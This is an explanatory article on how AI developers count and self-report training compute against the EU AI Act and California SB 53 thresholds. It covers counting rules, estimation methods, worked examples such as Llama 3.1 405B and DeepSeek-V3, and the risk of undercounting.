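# Self-reported training compute and the risk of undercounting against regulatory thresholds

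## Compute thresholds and the figures developers report

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set by law, above which training an AI model creates legal duties for its developer. The European Union and California both have one in force. In both places, the developer counts the computation and decides whether a model exceeds the threshold. If the count is too low, a model can exceed the threshold without anyone outside the company knowing, and the developer may never carry out the safety duties the law requires. How serious that risk is depends on what each law counts, how accurately a company can measure it, and how much of the result anyone else can check.

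### Operations and training runs

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The models these laws concern consist mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. During training, computer chips pass a large body of text, images or other data through the model and adjust the parameters a little at each step to improve its outputs.

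Training compute is a total number of operations. Chip makers advertise speeds in operations per second, and the abbreviations for the two are nearly identical. A cluster of chips running continuously at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^25 operations in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

The laws give their thresholds as powers of ten because the full numbers are too long to write out, with 10^25 being a one followed by twenty-five zeros. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, so California's threshold of 10^26 is ten times the main European threshold of 10^25. A model with a training total of 5 × 10^25 is at five times the European threshold but half the Californian one.

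### Why the laws count an input

Legislators are concerned with what a model can do, while compute is only an input to making it. But in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how it interprets the EU's AI Act, the European Commission rejects the alternative of a list of capabilities as unworkable because models and their uses vary so much. Compute is a single number, typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Doubling either the model or the data doubles the count, so one threshold can account for both. The Commission also considers compute "reasonably straightforward" for companies to estimate, an assumption on which the threshold depends.

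A company can estimate a model's training compute from its plans, before there is a model to test. A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage before the articles) states that because training takes considerable planning and companies allocate computing resources in advance, they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises why compute is useful to regulators: large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can in principle detect them; governments can restrict access to advanced chips; and operations can be counted, while algorithms and datasets are harder to quantify.

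Training compute is a crude measure of what a model can do. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and one example in its guidelines is a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech. It is more worrying when a model trained with less compute poses a serious risk. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

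A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training compute grows. Ansari puts the doubling time of training compute for frontier systems at about six months, which means the largest runs grow tenfold in roughly twenty months. Slower developers will then be reaching a threshold that once covered only the few largest models, while the leaders are far beyond it. A modest counting error can change the legal status of a model just below the threshold, but not that of a model at fifty times the threshold.

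### The European thresholds

The EU uses two compute thresholds with different legal standing. The lower one, 10^23, comes from the European Commission's guidelines, not the Act. It is an indicative criterion. A model trained with more compute than this should normally count as a general-purpose AI model if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a model and places it on the market) must then keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is roughly the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on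 the guidelines.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The cumulative total covers several training activities, and which ones to include is a large question of its own. A model presumed to have these capabilities is classed as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Commission can change the threshold, but it is still 10^25 in the July 2026 text, which includes the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act.

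A provider whose model passes the threshold must also notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows two weeks at most, counted either from when the model meets the requirement or from when "it becomes known that it will be met". The second date can fall long before the first because, under the guidelines, a provider should estimate the cumulative compute before starting the main training run. If the estimate reaches 10^25, the two weeks begin then. If it falls short, the provider should keep tracking actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life, including after release, and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold or is expected to.

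The notice must include the provider's compute estimate to two significant figures, for instance 2.3 × 10^25, and describe the estimation method, including any approximations. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. In the same notice, a provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

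A provider that puts its total training compute below 10^25, and expects it to stay there, sends no notice under Article 52. It has to keep documentation that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these models, can ask to see, but it does not routinely report a figure. As a rule, the Commission therefore gets figures only from companies that place themselves above the threshold. When an undercount wrongly puts a model below the threshold, the Commission usually receives no notice, and it cannot tell from this whether the model is well under the threshold or slightly over it.

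If the Commission learns of such a model by another route, it can designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the provider for failing to notify. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to a provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In every case the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. On that wording, a provider could be fined for a careless count but probably not for a careful estimate that later proves too low.

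These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement on 3 August. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, often described as a postponement of the AI Act, delays rules for high-risk AI systems in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. The power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect as scheduled.

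The Commission can now demand information and documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the preferred first step and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

### The American thresholds

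Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law defines a frontier model as a broadly capable, general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The AI Act's threshold differs slightly because it refers only to floating-point operations.

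California imposes a different kind of duty on developers above its threshold than Europe does. According to the summary in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), large developers must publish their safety frameworks, release transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summary lists no duty to notify the state that a model has passed 10^26. Developers judge for themselves whether they have passed the threshold, and the state may see only the documents they produce after deciding that they have. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that the Attorney General enforces the law through a civil penalty for noncompliance. To penalise a developer that wrongly considered itself outside the law, the Attorney General would first have to establish that the model's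 training compute exceeded the threshold.

New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws with their own definitions, so a compute count that a company prepared for California does not determine whether either state's law covers it.

At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training above a specified amount of compute. It also set a threshold for computing clusters, based on a speed of 10^20 operations per second and a minimum network bandwidth. The order was revoked in January 2025. Ansari still regards it as a useful precedent because it showed that a government can run a reporting scheme based on compute, though nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if a company tried to evade the scheme.

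### Three quantities behind one number

Suppose that a developer, invented for this purpose, is partway through training a model and records 8.0 × 10^24 operations so far. The European threshold is 10^25, so on these records the model has 2.0 × 10^24 operations to go. Whether that is reassuring depends on three separate quantities:

- The true total, *T*, is the number of operations that the developer has actually used up to a given day, on all the activities that the rule counts. There is a fact of the matter about *T*, but nobody observes it directly.
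- The reported figure, *R*, is what the developer states for the same day, here 8.0 × 10^24. The measurement error is *R* − *T*, and the developer has undercounted if *R* is smaller than *T*.
- The forecast, *F*, is an estimate of what the total will be when all the training is over. It includes operations that have not happened yet and that the developer may still decide to add or cancel.

The AI Act treats these three quantities differently. The presumption of systemic risk depends on *T*, the computation actually used, and the provider's duties begin when *T* passes 10^25, whatever its records show. The early duty to notify depends on *F*, because a provider must forecast a model's compute to know that it will meet the threshold. *R* triggers nothing by itself, but it is usually the only one of the three that a regulator could ask to see, and the developer will normally base *F* on it.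 If the invented developer has left some work out of its 8.0 × 10^24, it looks less likely to have crossed the threshold than it is, and its forecast probably starts too low as well.

None of this is a reason to think that 8.0 × 10^24 is wrong. A figure is unverified if nobody independent of the developer has checked it, and false if it differs from the true total under the rule that applies. People easily confuse the two, particularly when arguing about whether to trust AI companies. An unverified figure may be accurate, and an outsider who checks a figure against the developer's own incomplete records may not discover that it is false. A false figure is not necessarily dishonest, and the AI Act distinguishes negligence from intent. Two different figures for one model can both be correct if they cover different activities.

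The compute figures developers report generally seem to be unverified. Ansari compared the EU, the former US federal order and the United Kingdom in April 2026 and found that all three relied on self-reported compute. None had an independent technical way to verify that a reported total was accurate, that developers had disclosed every relevant training run, or that nobody had split up the work to avoid a threshold. The United Kingdom is an awkward fit for this comparison because its AI Security Institute evaluates models by voluntary agreement and no legal duty there depends on a compute count. The comparison does not cover US state laws, though the California Legislature's summary of SB 53 mentions no outside measurement of compute.

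The Commission's enforcement powers came into effect four months after Ansari's paper. It can now ask for the records behind a figure and fine a provider whose answer is misleading, so false reporting is riskier than before. But the documents it would receive are still the provider's own. Its power to evaluate models is of limited help, since testing a finished model's capabilities does not reveal how many operations went into it. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reports an open letter of November 2026 to EU leaders from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories said that the Act's most demanding obligations still rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and gave compute use as one of two examples.

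## What counts as cumulative training compute

A large model usually goes through several kinds of training. Pre-training, which typically takes most of the operations, teaches it general patterns from an enormous dataset. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring process rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The developer also uses a lot of compute outside the training itself to generate synthetic data (training examples written by models instead of people), test the model, and run experiments that it later abandons.

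Nobody can calculate cumulative training compute until a rule determines what to include in the total. Two people who apply different rules to the same complete logs will reach different totals because of a difference in scope, not an undercount.

The choice of rule mattered less when pre-training used far more compute than everything else. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, the study cites an estimate that about 20% of the compute budget went to training after pre-training. Erben, Negele and colleagues add that they would probably not have expected such a shift a year earlier. If a model is near a threshold,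 whether that 20% is counted can decide its legal status.

### The European rule

A recital of the AI Act describes cumulative compute as covering activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It gives examples of what to include and exclude, but considers a complete list unfeasible because training methods vary so much and change so fast. It also warns that the list of exclusions may change. The Commission's web page for the text, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists only the version of 18 July 2025.

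The annex defines "training compute" in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, the term covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. To assess whether a model has systemic risk, the provider must use the wider cumulative total. A provider may therefore need the narrow count for the 10^23 threshold and the wider one for 10^25, and could correctly give the same regulator two figures for one model.

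The wide count works as follows:

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? | Reason given in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other compute directly behind parameter updates | Yes | Contributes to the model's capabilities |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes | The whole batch was necessary to obtain the selected samples |
| Training weights that the developer merges, averages or starts from | Yes | None specific to this case |
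| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | May be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) | No | Purely diagnostic, with no gain in capabilities |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic data experiments | No | Helps only through lessons that people learn |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | None |
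| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No | None |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No | None |

The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data for training, including samples the developer discards. In their example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. But the guidelines exclude failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. If a developer generates ten batches of data and uses one, the other nine could be rejected samples, which count, or failed experiments, which do not. The annex does not specify how to distinguish the two, and a developer close to the threshold has an incentive to classify the unused batches as failed experiments.

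The exclusion for public data has no exception for synthetic data that the provider itself generated and published. On a literal reading, a provider could reduce its compute total by releasing its synthetic dataset, although competitors could then use it for free.

If a developer merges several models' weights (the learned values of their parameters) or starts training from an existing set, the compute that produced those weights counts toward the new model's total. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network process each input. Under the Commission's wording, the total appears to be 10^26. Erben and colleagues would by default use the largest single figure, 10^25, because combining existing models does not necessarily create new capabilities. They acknowledge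 that a developer could exploit this approach by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. Before the guidelines existed, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, noted that adding up every component can overstate the risk, while counting each separately can miss the risk of the whole.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher (or parent). The student's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Compute used to run the teacher to generate private training data does count, under the rule on synthetic data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) reports that the Commission's earlier draft supported counting teacher models' compute. The final text reversed this without giving a reason.

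The guidelines similarly exclude the compute used to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, but do not mention the compute used to run it. Under the general rule, a provider should probably count the compute used to run the reward model, because the scores shape what the main model learns.

During training, a chip can discard intermediate results, called activations, to free memory and calculate them again when it needs them. This recomputation produces only values that the chip already had, which is probably why the Commission excludes it.

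The count continues after release because any further development by the original provider belongs to the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines. The provider therefore cannot restart the count by calling an update a new model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, other companies that modify the model become providers only if their modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

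### One model, several totals

Suppose a second hypothetical developer has finished a model and kept perfect records. Pre-training took 7.0 × 10^24 operations and reinforcement learning took 1.5 × 10^24. Generating synthetic data took another 1.8 × 10^24. The developer has not published this data and kept one sample in ten for training.

Under the Commission's rule, all three amounts count:

7.0 × 10^24 + 1.5 × 10^24 + 1.8 × 10^24 = 10.3 × 10^24 = 1.03 × 10^25

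The model is 3% over the threshold. The developer might, however, count compute only for the synthetic data it used. If each sample took about the same compute, the last item would fall to 0.18 × 10^24 and the total to about 8.7 × 10^24. The model would then appear to be 13% below the threshold, and the developer would conclude that it had no duty to notify.

Under the AI Act, 8.7 × 10^24 is an undercount, though it could be a correct count of something else, such as the compute that went into the data and training steps that shaped the finished model. The mistake is easy to make because an engineer asked about the training data would naturally look at the dataset the model was trained on, which doesn't include the other nine-tenths.

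If the same developer published the data it kept, a literal reading of the guidelines would remove the whole 1.8 × 10^24 and leave 8.5 × 10^24. The model would be unchanged but would no longer exceed the threshold.

### California's shorter definition

Under SB 53, a model's training compute includes the compute used for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other material modifications" the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* interprets this as a cumulative total over the initial training and everything that follows.

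The definition does not mention synthetic data, distillation, merged weights, evaluations or abandoned runs. It also does not define what makes a modification material. Because it lists what the count must include but not what a developer may leave out, a developer could argue that anything unlisted is excluded, and the Attorney General could argue that the list is only a minimum.

If the invented model used ten times as much compute, pre-training and reinforcement learning would come to 8.5 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold of 10^26. Including the compute used to generate synthetic data would bring the total to 1.03 × 10^26, above the threshold. The European guidelines specify whether to include that compute, but the Californian definition does not mention it and so leaves the decision to the developer's judgement.

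It is also unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the compute used to train the original. Suppose the original took 9.9 × 10^25 operations and the fine-tuning adds 2 × 10^24. If the original run counts towards the company's total, a modification of about 2% produces a frontier model of 1.01 × 10^26 operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, the same modification would fall far short of the one-third test, and the company would not normally become a provider.

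SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning an already covered model would have created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 uses a single total instead. According to an Assembly committee document on its amendments, legislators also removed from SB 53 a power for the Attorney General to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers, and replaced it with annual recommendations to the Legislature from the state's Department of Technology. Any binding clarification of how to count compute therefore seems to be up to legislators or the courts.

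### DeepSeek-V3: an undercount or a partial cost?

The argument over DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how easily people confuse training compute with the cost of development. DeepSeek (2024) reported that the full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, extending the length of text that the model can handle took 119,000, and the remaining training took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which brought the total to $5.576 million.

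The figure widely quoted as the cost of building DeepSeek's model covered only the official training run, as DeepSeek had stated. It left out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers remove or change one part of a design to see how much it matters.

DeepSeek's published figure leaves out ablation experiments, but this is not an undercount under the European rule. Ablations help the final model only by showing people which design to choose, so they fit the Commission's exclusion for exploratory research. A regulator applying the guidelines therefore doesn't need to count them, although someone estimating what it would cost to repeat DeepSeek's achievement from scratch would.

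Distillation complicates the count, because DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to pass reasoning skills to V3. Casper and colleagues object that the widely quoted budget omits the compute used to train R1, which makes the project look much cheaper than it was. The final guidelines permit that omission because R1 was a parent model, but they require a provider to count the compute used to run R1 to generate private training examples. DeepSeek's cost breakdown doesn't list this separately, and it is unclear whether the 5,000 hours include it. If they do not, the figure is an undercount under the European rule.

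The scope of DeepSeek-V3's reported compute is disputed, but the activities it leaves out would almost certainly be too small to bring the model to the European threshold of 10^25 operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the model's design that training took 2.9 × 10^24 operations. That implies about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's own figure. The missing activities would have to add another 7.1 × 10^24 operations to reach the threshold, well over twice the estimate for the training itself. Even if R1 had taken as much compute as V3 and the rule counted all of it, the total would be only 5.8 × 10^24.

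### The case for counting more

Casper and colleagues think that rules like the Commission's leave out too much. They argue that once a legal duty depends on a number, developers have a reason to move activities outside the count. They propose seven principles for counting both compute and cost.

The first approach is to count all the compute the developer uses in the work leading up to the final system, including data preparation, teacher models, discarded branches of training and recomputation. A calculation counts if the hardware performed it, even if the developer could in theory have built the model without it. The main aim is to close the "distillation loophole", in which a developer trains a very large teacher, uses it to train a student with little compute, and reports only the student's compute.

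Two exemptions limit this broad rule. The second principle lets developers leave out the compute used to produce existing open resources that they obtain for free, since records of these resources' origins are often poor and anyone can use them. But regulators might count a resource that the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for instance within six months. This would prevent the hypothetical developer from leaving 1.8 × 10^24 operations out of its count by publishing its own data. The third principle exempts work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, to avoid discouraging that work. The European rule exempts safety tests but not refusal training, which changes the model's parameters.

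Under the remaining principles, developers could use reasonable estimates where precise information is unavailable, but they would have to submit an itemised report that auditors can check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption. The law would set separate thresholds for cost and compute because a developer can trade one for the other. For example, paying people to write data costs more than generating synthetic data, but it avoids the large amount of compute that generation needs. Regulators would update both the thresholds and the counting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

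Erben and colleagues advise against excluding a technique from the count because of its purpose, even when that purpose is safety. Safety techniques can also make a model more capable, and it is often hard to separate the two effects. Casper and colleagues recognise this difficulty and would require the developer to justify each exemption in an auditable report. That seems workable for a filter that removes illegal images from the training data, but it is harder to see how an auditor would classify a round of reinforcement learning that made a model both more helpful and less likely to assist with crime.

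### The practical objection

The main argument against a wider count is that developers could not apply it consistently. Erben and colleagues develop this argument most fully for synthetic data. The same example can take very different amounts of compute to generate, depending on how many attempts were rejected first. A dataset can also be used for years to train many models, so it is unclear which model's training its compute should count toward. Some datasets are made with models from companies that disclose nothing about their compute. For example, UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers, used 17 models, many of them closed. An auditor who inspects a dataset may also be unable to tell which parts a model wrote or which model wrote them.

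Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule, under which computation counts if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. The second condition covers systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it only about 10^11, so counting only parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the computation. Those games were tailored to the model at that moment and were much less useful for training another. Ordinary synthetic data is reusable, so Erben and colleagues would exclude it, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recital includes it.

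If its synthetic data is reusable, the invented model's total under this rule is 8.5 × 10^24, below the threshold. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. The synthetic data is 17% of the invented model's wide total, so this allowance alone could hide that the model exceeds the threshold. They defend the allowance by arguing that thresholds work on a scale of powers of ten. This is a reasonable defense for models far from the threshold but a weak one for models near it.

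The practical objection is strongest for data that a developer bought or obtained elsewhere, and much weaker for data it generated on its own chips, provided it kept the records. The rejection rate does not matter for self-generated data because, under the Commission's rule, the compute for the whole batch counts, including rejected samples. If several models use the batch, each model's total can include all of that compute, since the threshold applies to each model separately.

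Practicality also doesn't explain why the Commission excludes every parent model's training compute, since a company that distils its own large model presumably has some record of that compute. A better reason is that the parent's compute is a poor guide to the student's capability. Erben and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to convert the compute used for an auxiliary model into the capability another model gains from it. A company might train dozens of small students from one parent, and counting the parent's full compute towards each would put even a weak student above the threshold. The exclusion prevents this, but it also allows a strong student to stay below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model on the basis of its capabilities, if it becomes aware of the model.

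Casper and colleagues concede that their approach would add to the regulatory burden, require companies to share sensitive information, and leave some cases unclear, such as basic research that serves several models. But itemised reports would be useful under any of these rules. In the invented example, an official could use the three amounts and the share of synthetic data kept to work out all the totals and see why they differ. The official could not tell from the figure of 8.7 × 10^24 alone whether the developer had made a mistake or followed another rule.

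## How training compute is measured and how large honest errors are

Once a rule settles which activities count, developers calculate how many operations those activities took instead of counting each one. They work from records they already keep, using either the chips' running time or both the model's size and the amount of data it processed. The European Commission's guidelines describe these two methods and let providers use either, or another method altogether.

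There is no standard method for measuring training compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry comment on the draft guidelines, warned that this could make companies' figures hard to compare, and asked the Commission to accept robust estimates in the meantime. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, acknowledge the ambiguity but do not think the exact method is critical, because the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, it grows by 30% in roughly ten weeks, but this does not resolve the ambiguity for a model just below a threshold.

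### Estimating from the chips

The hardware-based estimate multiplies four quantities:

C = N · L · H · U

*N* is the number of chips and *L* is the time they ran, in seconds. *H* is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and *U* is utilisation, the share of that peak the training run achieved. Chips fall well short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Large runs spread over many chips typically reach 30–50% utilisation, according to *Estimation*, the documentation for the research organisation Epoch AI's database of AI models.

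One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. The H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23

If the real utilisation were 30%, the total would be 4.0 × 10^23. The chip-hours and the peak speed are usually easy to look up, so most of the uncertainty in this method comes from *U*.

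### Estimating from the model

The architecture-based estimate doesn't involve the chips at all. For many language models it is:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model processes during training. The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, because the model multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes four. It calculates how the error depends on each parameter and how it depends on the values from the previous layer, and each calculation takes as many operations as the forward pass.

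*D* counts the tokens processed, so a developer that goes through its dataset several times must count each pass. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. Counting the dataset only once would make the total 164 times too small.

Epoch AI prefers the formula to the hardware method when it has enough information, because the formula doesn't require guessing utilisation. A developer that has measured its own utilisation has less reason to prefer the formula. The hardware method also counts any work the chips did that the formula leaves out.

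### Where the factor of 6 fails

The formula suits dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of them. Qwen3-Next, one of the models used in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026), has 80 billion parameters, but only 3 billion are active for each token. For such a model, *P* should be the number of active parameters, and using the total would make the estimate about 27 times too high. The Commission defines *P* as the total number of parameters but offers the formula only for "some dense large language models", so a provider that overlooks this restriction could badly overcount.

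Long inputs cause an error in the opposite direction. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the others in the input. This takes operations that 6 · P · D leaves out, because they combine tokens with each other and not with parameters. From the layer formulas that Epoch AI publishes, the extra operations per token in a standard model come to about:

12 × layers × width × context length

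Width is the number of values that represent each token, and context length is the number of tokens the model handles at once. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. With a context of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 2.0 × 10^11 operations per token, or 8% of 6 · P. With a context of 131,072 tokens, it adds 3.2 × 10^12, which is more than 6 · P.

The Commission restricts the formula to "large" models to keep this error negligible, but its test is too weak. A provider divides the context length by twelve and checks that the model has significantly more parameters than that. For the longer context above, the result is about 11,000, so Llama, with 405 billion parameters, passes easily even though attention more than doubles the operations per token. The test would make more sense if it compared the result with the model's width instead of its parameter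 count.

Developers can also design attention to use less compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page lists a report from September 2026 in which the delay before an answer grew with the square of the input length for two GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to it for Claude 5. Delay doesn't measure training compute, but the difference suggests that outsiders cannot assume one standard figure for attention compute.

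Reinforcement learning needs a different calculation because the model generates text as well as learning from it. For a model with P parameters, generating a token takes only a forward pass, about 2 · P operations, while learning from it takes 6 · P. The developer therefore needs separate counts of the tokens generated and the tokens used for learning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related technique that Meta used after pre-training. For each prompt, the model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers, and a reward model helped select the ones for fine-tuning.

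Suppose all the answers are equally long and the developer keeps one per prompt. Generating them takes 20 · P to 60 · P operations for each token kept, and one round of training on that token takes another 6 · P. A developer that applied 6 · P · D only to the fine-tuning data would miss between 77% and 91% of these operations, even though the discarded answers count under the Commission's rule. The hardware method would include the missing operations if the developer logged the chip-hours for generation. It would need a separate utilisation figure for that stage, since chips usually run further below their peak when they produce text one token at a time.

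### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This matches the compute budget that Meta gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. For the hardware estimate, Meta's model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips. Meta reports utilisation of 38–43%, depending on how it set up the run:

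(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.38 ≈ 4.2 × 10^25

(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.43 ≈ 4.7 × 10^25

The hardware estimate is 10–25% higher. The two would agree if average utilisation over all those chip-hours were about 35%, which is below every figure Meta reports.

Idle time could explain much of the gap. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, about one every three hours. After an interruption, a run restarts from its last saved copy and repeats the steps since then. Meta says more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training. If the GPU-hours include the rest, and the utilisation figures cover only the time the system was running, the hardware estimate is up to a tenth too high. Removing a tenth gives 3.8–4.2 × 10^25.

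Attention probably contributes too, by adding operations that 6 · P leaves out. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for this model give 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, or about 2.65 × 10^12 per token. That is 9% more than 6 · P, and over 15.6 trillion tokens it totals 4.1 × 10^25. Meta also used about 800 billion tokens to train the model on longer inputs. Attention would have added another 0.24 × 10^25 if all of those inputs had been the maximum length, but Meta lengthened the context in six stages, so the real addition was smaller.

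Meta's utilisation figures almost certainly include attention. Meta reports 38% utilisation even for inputs of 131,072 tokens, where attention takes more than half of the operations. If the 38% excluded attention, the chips would have been running at nearly 90% of their peak speed, which is implausible. The two estimates therefore seem to count different operations. It is also uncertain how many attention operations the chips performed, because a language model relates each token only to earlier ones, and efficient software can therefore skip about half of the attention work that the standard formulas count.

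The GPU-hours may also cover fine-tuning, which the 15.6 trillion tokens do not, but this is likely a small part of the gap. Heim and Koessler say fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. The model card describes the hours only as the total "required for training each model", so the published figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

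The gap between the two estimates doesn't affect the legal status of Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute is around four times the European threshold on either one. It would matter more for a smaller model. If the invented developer had calculated its 8.0 × 10^24 from its model's architecture, a hardware estimate 10–25% higher would be between 8.8 × 10^24 and about 10^25, which is the threshold.

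The architecture-based estimate can also be the higher one. For Llama 2 70B, an earlier Meta model, Epoch AI calculates 7.7 × 10^23 from the hardware, assuming 40% utilisation, and 8.4 × 10^23 from the architecture. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimates as one way to verify a declared figure. On the evidence of these two models, a gap of 10% or even 25% would not be suspicious on its own.

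### Other ways to get the inputs wrong

A developer that measures utilisation can still use the wrong kind. Epoch AI distinguishes model utilisation, which counts only the operations that training the model requires, from hardware utilisation, which counts everything the chips did. The two differ mainly when the chips recompute activations. With full recomputation, the chips repeat the whole forward pass, so they perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) cites a training-time formula with this factor of 8, from the Megatron-LM training software.

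Because the Commission excludes recomputation, a developer that used hardware utilisation for such a run would overstate its total by a third. A developer that corrected for recomputation that never happened would understate its total by a quarter. Meta avoided recomputation when it trained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, so recomputation probably explains little of the Llama gap.

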